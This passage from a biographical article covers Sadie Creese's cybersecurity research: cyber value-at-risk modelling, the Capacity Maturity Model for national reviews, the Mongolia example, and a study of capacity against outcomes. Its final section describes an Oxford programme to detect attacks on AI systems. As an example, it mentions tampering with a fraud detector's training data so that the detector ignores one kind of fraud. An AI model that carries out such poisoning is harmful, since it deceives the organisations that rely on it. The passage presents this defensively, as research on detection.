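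A real organisation has too many assets, attacks and controls to work through by hand, so the researchers used Monte Carlo simulation. The computer runs the model many times, randomly varying which events happen and which controls fail, and records the total loss each time. In one example, the researchers compared two systems that were identical except that one encrypted its data. With controls of medium effectiveness, encryption reduced the largest losses likely to occur from around $60 million to around $20 million.

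The researchers also set conditions that the calculation should meet. They called these "healthiness conditions", a term Creese's group had used at Warwick for its logic of consent. Greater threats, more valuable assets and closer links between assets should all increase the value-at-risk, and more effective controls should reduce it. The largest possible loss must not exceed the sum of the separate losses. These conditions can expose errors in the software, but a program could satisfy all of them and still predict the wrong amounts.

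The lack of data that had prevented a ranking of controls in 2016 persisted. The researchers chose the works-or-fails rule because there was too little evidence to support anything more detailed, and they assumed the levels of effectiveness in the example. The fall from $60 million to $20 million therefore illustrates the method and does not measure what encryption saves. In 2020 the team's next step was to put the model into use and improve its predictions. Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues, including Creese and Axon, published the work in a security journal as *A System to Calculate Cyber-Value-at-Risk* (2022).

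## Measuring national cybersecurity, advising institutions and detecting attacks on AI, 2013 to 2026

Creese also leads research on how well countries can protect themselves online, an initiative that the British government started. In Budapest on 4 October 2012, William Hague, the Foreign Secretary, and Francis Maude, the minister for cybersecurity, announced a centre for this work. The UK government's *UK announces extra funding for cyber security capacity building* (2012) argues that some countries lacked the means to police the internet, which gave criminals and terrorists a refuge, so Britain could protect its own networks only by helping others protect theirs. The centre would give countries independent advice, and the initiative would receive £2 million a year.

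In April 2013 the UK government chose the Oxford Martin School, an Oxford institute for research on global problems, to host the Cyber Security Capacity Building Centre, and the school's director announced that Creese would head it. The government's *Oxford will host Cyber Security Capacity Building Centre* (2013) gives Oxford's share as £500,000 a year. According to the Oxford Martin School, this money was for two years, but the Foreign Office kept funding the centre afterwards.

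Ed Vaizey, another minister, opened the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre on 25 November 2013. The Oxford Martin School's *Minister launches Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre* (2013) reports that Creese promised "metrics for cyber security development" at the opening. The government's 2012 objectives were to help countries find assistance, increase its supply and spread good practice. They did not include measuring countries, so measurement was probably Oxford's idea.

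Creese shared the work with groups of experts who studied different parts of the problem. Andrew Martin and David Upton, her colleagues on other Oxford projects, led the group on skills. In an early brochure from the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, Creese explained that countries needed to measure their cybersecurity over time "so we can check that we are investing in the right way".

### The Capacity Maturity Model

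The result was the Capacity Maturity Model, which grades a country's cybersecurity capacity in stages. The Centre first published it in late 2014 and revised it in 2016 and 2021. The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations (CMM)* (2021) divides capacity into five "dimensions":

- **Policy and strategy:** national plans, responses to major incidents, and protection of essential services.
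- **Culture and society:** public habits, trust in online services, and ways to report cybercrime.
- **Knowledge and capabilities:** awareness campaigns, education, professional training and research.
- **Law and regulation:** suitable laws, and police and courts that can enforce them.
- **Standards and technologies:** security controls, reliable software and networks, and a market for security products.

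The dimensions contain 23 factors, such as cybersecurity education. Most factors have several aspects, and each aspect has a checklist of indicators for every stage. Most of the almost 800 indicators are yes-or-no tests of whether a country can produce specific evidence.

The five stages have the same general meaning throughout the model:

1. **Start-up:** there is nothing in place, or only early discussion.
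2. **Formative:** some activity has begun, but it may be new or disorganised.
3. **Established:** the main elements exist and evidence shows that they work.
4. **Strategic:** the country has decided which elements matter most in its circumstances.
5. **Dynamic:** the country can change its strategy quickly as threats change, and it leads internationally.

A country reaches a stage only if it can show evidence for every indicator at that stage. For example, government awareness campaigns cannot be "established" unless the national programme has explicit links to the national cybersecurity strategy. A factor takes the grade of its weakest aspect, so if two aspects are established and a third is formative, the factor is formative. This makes it hard for a country to hide a weakness behind its strengths, but countries with the same grade can differ considerably.

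In a 2020 working paper, Creese and her co-authors described how researchers usually gather evidence. Two to four researchers visit the country for three or four days and hold about ten discussions of around two hours, each with 5 to 15 people. Participants come from government, the police, business, universities and civil society. At least two groups discuss each dimension, so the researchers can compare their accounts. The researchers also study documents before and after the visit. They look for the most credible account rather than taking a vote or giving every opinion equal weight.

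The government then sees the grades and discusses them with the researchers until both sides agree, which can lengthen the process by up to a year. These discussions let officials correct mistakes, but also argue for better grades. The government owns the final report and decides whether to publish it.

### An example: Mongolia

The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Cybersecurity Capacity Review Mongolia* (2025) is a recent example. Mongolia's digital ministry invited the researchers, and Britain and Japan paid for the review. Louise Axon, who had written papers with Creese while a doctoral student, led it with Joe Fulwood, and Michael Goldsmith approved the report. The review does not list Creese among its researchers or reviewers, which suggests that the reviews no longer depend on her.

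The discussions took place from 2 to 7 October 2024. The team completed a first draft in December, received two rounds of comments from its hosts, and submitted the final report on 5 February 2025.

The researchers graded Mongolia's national strategy "formative to established", presumably because its aspects were at different stages. The government had approved its first cybersecurity strategy in December 2022, after surveying more than 600 public bodies and operators of essential systems. The strategy had measurable targets, and a separate action plan assigned each task to particular organisations.

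Other evidence supported a lower grade. Mongolia had not completed a full assessment of its national risks. The council that coordinated the strategy was supposed to hold meetings every quarter but had held few. It was unclear whether the government had secured all the money. The action plan was confidential, so the researchers had to rely on participants' accounts of it.

The rest of the review also found new institutions that were not yet working properly. A 2021 law required operators of essential systems to assess their risks every year, but it would not be enforced until 2025. New emergency teams were supposed to record incidents in databases that did not yet fully work. Every group agreed that Mongolia had too few cybersecurity specialists, and universities struggled to keep teachers because companies paid more.

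### How far the model has spread

By June 2025 the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre and its partners had completed more than 140 reviews, according to the Centre's page *CMM Reviews Around the World*. The page lists 96 different countries, most of them low- or middle-income, although it gives the total as "over 96" and lists Ivory Coast twice. Partners such as the World Bank and the Organization of American States carried out many of the reviews without the Oxford team.

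Some richer countries have also taken part. Creese co-wrote the Centre's *Cybersecurity Capacity Review of the United Kingdom* (Bada, Arreguín-Toft and colleagues, 2016). The UK government was the Centre's main funder. Switzerland published its own review in 2020, hoping to build trust and encourage other countries to do the same, according to the Swiss government's *The strengths and weaknesses of Swiss cybersecurity*.

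An independent study for the Foreign Office concluded that reviews help governments cooperate internally, justify spending and write national strategies. These effects are useful but do not show that a country becomes safer.

### Does greater capacity lead to better results?

*Cybersecurity Capacity Building*, a 2020 working paper by Creese, Dutton and colleagues, tried to answer this question with data from 73 countries. A journal published the final version in 2021. The Centre or its partners had visited 42 of the countries. The other 31, all in Latin America and the Caribbean, had answered questionnaires from the Organization of American States.

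The researchers numbered the stages from 1 to 5 and averaged each country's grades. The mean country score was 1.67, and 58 countries scored below 2, the value for the "formative" stage. The highest score was 3.28.

They then compared these scores with six outcomes, using regression to allow for each country's wealth, its number of internet users and the share of its population online. The table shows the estimated difference between two otherwise similar countries whose capacity scores are one stage apart.

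| Outcome | Countries with data | Difference in the higher-capacity country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of software that is unlicensed | 40 | 18 percentage points lower |
| Share of computers that encounter malware | 41 | 5 points lower, not statistically significant |
| Use of digital technology by individuals, scored 1 to 7 | 58 | 0.61 higher |
| Use by businesses, scored 1 to 7 | 58 | 0.60 higher |
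| Use by government, scored 1 to 7 | 58 | 0.69 higher |
| Political voice and freedom of expression, roughly −2.5 to 2.5 | 73 | 0.56 higher |

Creese and her co-authors concluded that building capacity matters. However, the result for malware, the outcome closest to security itself, is the least certain. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 15 percentage points to a rise of about 5. The researchers attributed this uncertainty partly to the small number of countries with data. The malware figures also came only from computers running Microsoft's security products, so they missed many machines with unlicensed software.

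Some of the other results may partly reflect how the model grades countries. Protection of freedom of expression and public trust in online government services both count towards a country's grade, so grades should rise with political freedom and digital government even if security had no effect on either.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. The study used one set of grades for each country, so it could not test whether results improved after capacity rose. The digital technology scores ended in 2016 and the malware data in early 2017, but the Centre's reviews continued until 2020, so for some countries the supposed effect was measured before the cause. A competent government might produce both better security and better results in other areas.

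Wealth is a particular problem because regression cannot reliably separate its effects from those of capacity. Among the countries with data on malware or unlicensed software, the correlation between the two was about 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match, and there were only about 40 such countries.

The working paper also overstates how strongly income per person predicts capacity. It reports that a 1% increase in income would raise the capacity score by 0.22, but the calculation used the logarithm of income, so the correct figure is about 0.002. Even doubling a country's income would correspond to a rise of about 0.15.

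A second study, *The social and cultural shaping of cybersecurity capacity building* (Creese, Dutton and Esteve-González, 2021), covered 78 countries and focused on attitudes and habits. It found that economic development and the scale of internet use explained most of the differences between regions. Some countries still did better or worse than these factors predicted, and studying them might reveal which policies help.

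Repeated reviews would provide stronger evidence, because researchers could check whether countries that improved their capacity later suffered fewer attacks. Latin America and the Caribbean are the best place to try this, since the Organization of American States and the Inter-American Development Bank published regional reports in 2016 and 2020, and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre announced a third in December 2025.

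### The partnership with Victoria

In 2015 the Centre agreed its first regional partnership, with the Australian state of Victoria. The state government was setting up the Oceania Cyber Security Centre in Melbourne with eight universities, and the new centre would use the Capacity Maturity Model in its region. Creese said in the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *New Cooperation for Cybersecurity Research* that the aim was for the model to become "a common framework for effective cybersecurity" internationally.

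The partners hoped to review 15 countries in Oceania by 2019. The Oceania Cyber Security Centre took part in its first review in North Macedonia in February 2018 and began its Pacific reviews in Samoa that April. According to the Oxford list, it had reviewed only five Pacific countries by the end of 2019 and ten by the end of 2024. The agreement still gave the region a team that could carry out reviews independently. A centre for southern Africa, based on the same model, was conducting reviews by 2020.

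### Advisory roles

Creese has also advised several other institutions. Most of the evidence comes from undated biographies, so the status of some roles is uncertain.

| Institution | Role | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK research councils' Global Uncertainties programme | Member of the strategic advisory group | Past; held after she joined Oxford in 2011 |
| World Economic Forum's Centre for Cybersecurity | Member of the advisory board | Past |
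| Japanese government and World Economic Forum | Technical adviser on international data flows | Past |
| Lloyd's Register Foundation | Co-chair of a review of industrial cybersecurity | Probably past |
| Oceania Cyber Security Centre | Member of the advisory board | Probably current |
| World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance | Member of the steering committee | Current in a biography from 2024 or later |

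Biographies disagree about whether Creese is still on the cybersecurity board of the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders. The Oceania Cyber Security Centre lists her as a current member, but the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, whose biography is more likely to be up to date, uses the past tense. She also led Oxford's part in the Forum's "Cybercrime 2025" project, which considered the problems that new technology would create for world leaders. The insurer AXIS funded this research as well as her work on cyber value-at-risk.

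The Japanese project, "Advancing the Osaka Track", concerned how governments should regulate data that crosses borders. The Lloyd's Register Foundation review looked for gaps in the technology available to protect industrial equipment connected to the internet. Creese's biography at the Capacity Centre describes this review as under way, but it also lists other projects that have since produced their results.

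The biographies do not link any policy or decision to her advice. Her influence on governments is easier to trace through the Capacity Maturity Model.

### Detecting attacks on AI

In September 2024 the Oxford Martin School announced a research programme on AI threat detection, with Creese as director. Organisations normally protect their computers by trying to prevent attacks, detecting those that succeed, and recovering from the damage. Researchers were working on removing weaknesses from AI, but an organisation might not notice if an attacker had already got into its AI systems. In the Oxford Martin School's *New programmes focus on AI threats, ‘second-life’ EV batteries* (2024), Creese said that "currently we have no means to detect threats compromising the AI systems".

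An attack on AI can be hard to detect. For instance, someone who tampers with the data used to train a fraud detector might teach it to ignore one kind of fraud. It would still catch the others, so its owner might have no reason to suspect an attack.

The programme plans to build a tool that continuously monitors AI systems for signs of an attack. The Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on AI Threat Detection* explains that the researchers will look for these signs in the data entering a system, the model, and its interactions with users and other software. They must also find out how the signs and the accuracy of detection vary with the type of AI and how organisations use it.

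A second aim is to create a database of how different AI models respond to different attacks. This would let the researchers test the tool on known attacks, which was difficult in Creese's earlier trials of software for detecting insider threats. The programme's page describes the plans but no finished tool or database, so it is unclear how much of this work was complete by late 2026.

The Capacity Centre also worked with the World Economic Forum on a 2025 report, *AI and Cyber: Balancing Risks and Rewards*, and developed a way to assess whether countries are ready for the security risks of AI. The researchers first tried this assessment at a one-day workshop in Mongolia in February 2025 and gave the government recommendations for improvement. They held related events in Mexico and South Africa later that year.

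The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Reviewing the Impacts of National AI Readiness Assessments* reports that the Mongolian trial helped make AI a higher priority and encouraged officials to think about its risks. The evidence is testimonials the Centre collected over 12 months. Mongolia declared 2026 its "Year of Big Data and AI", but it might have done so without the workshop, because governments in many countries were paying more attention to AI at the time.
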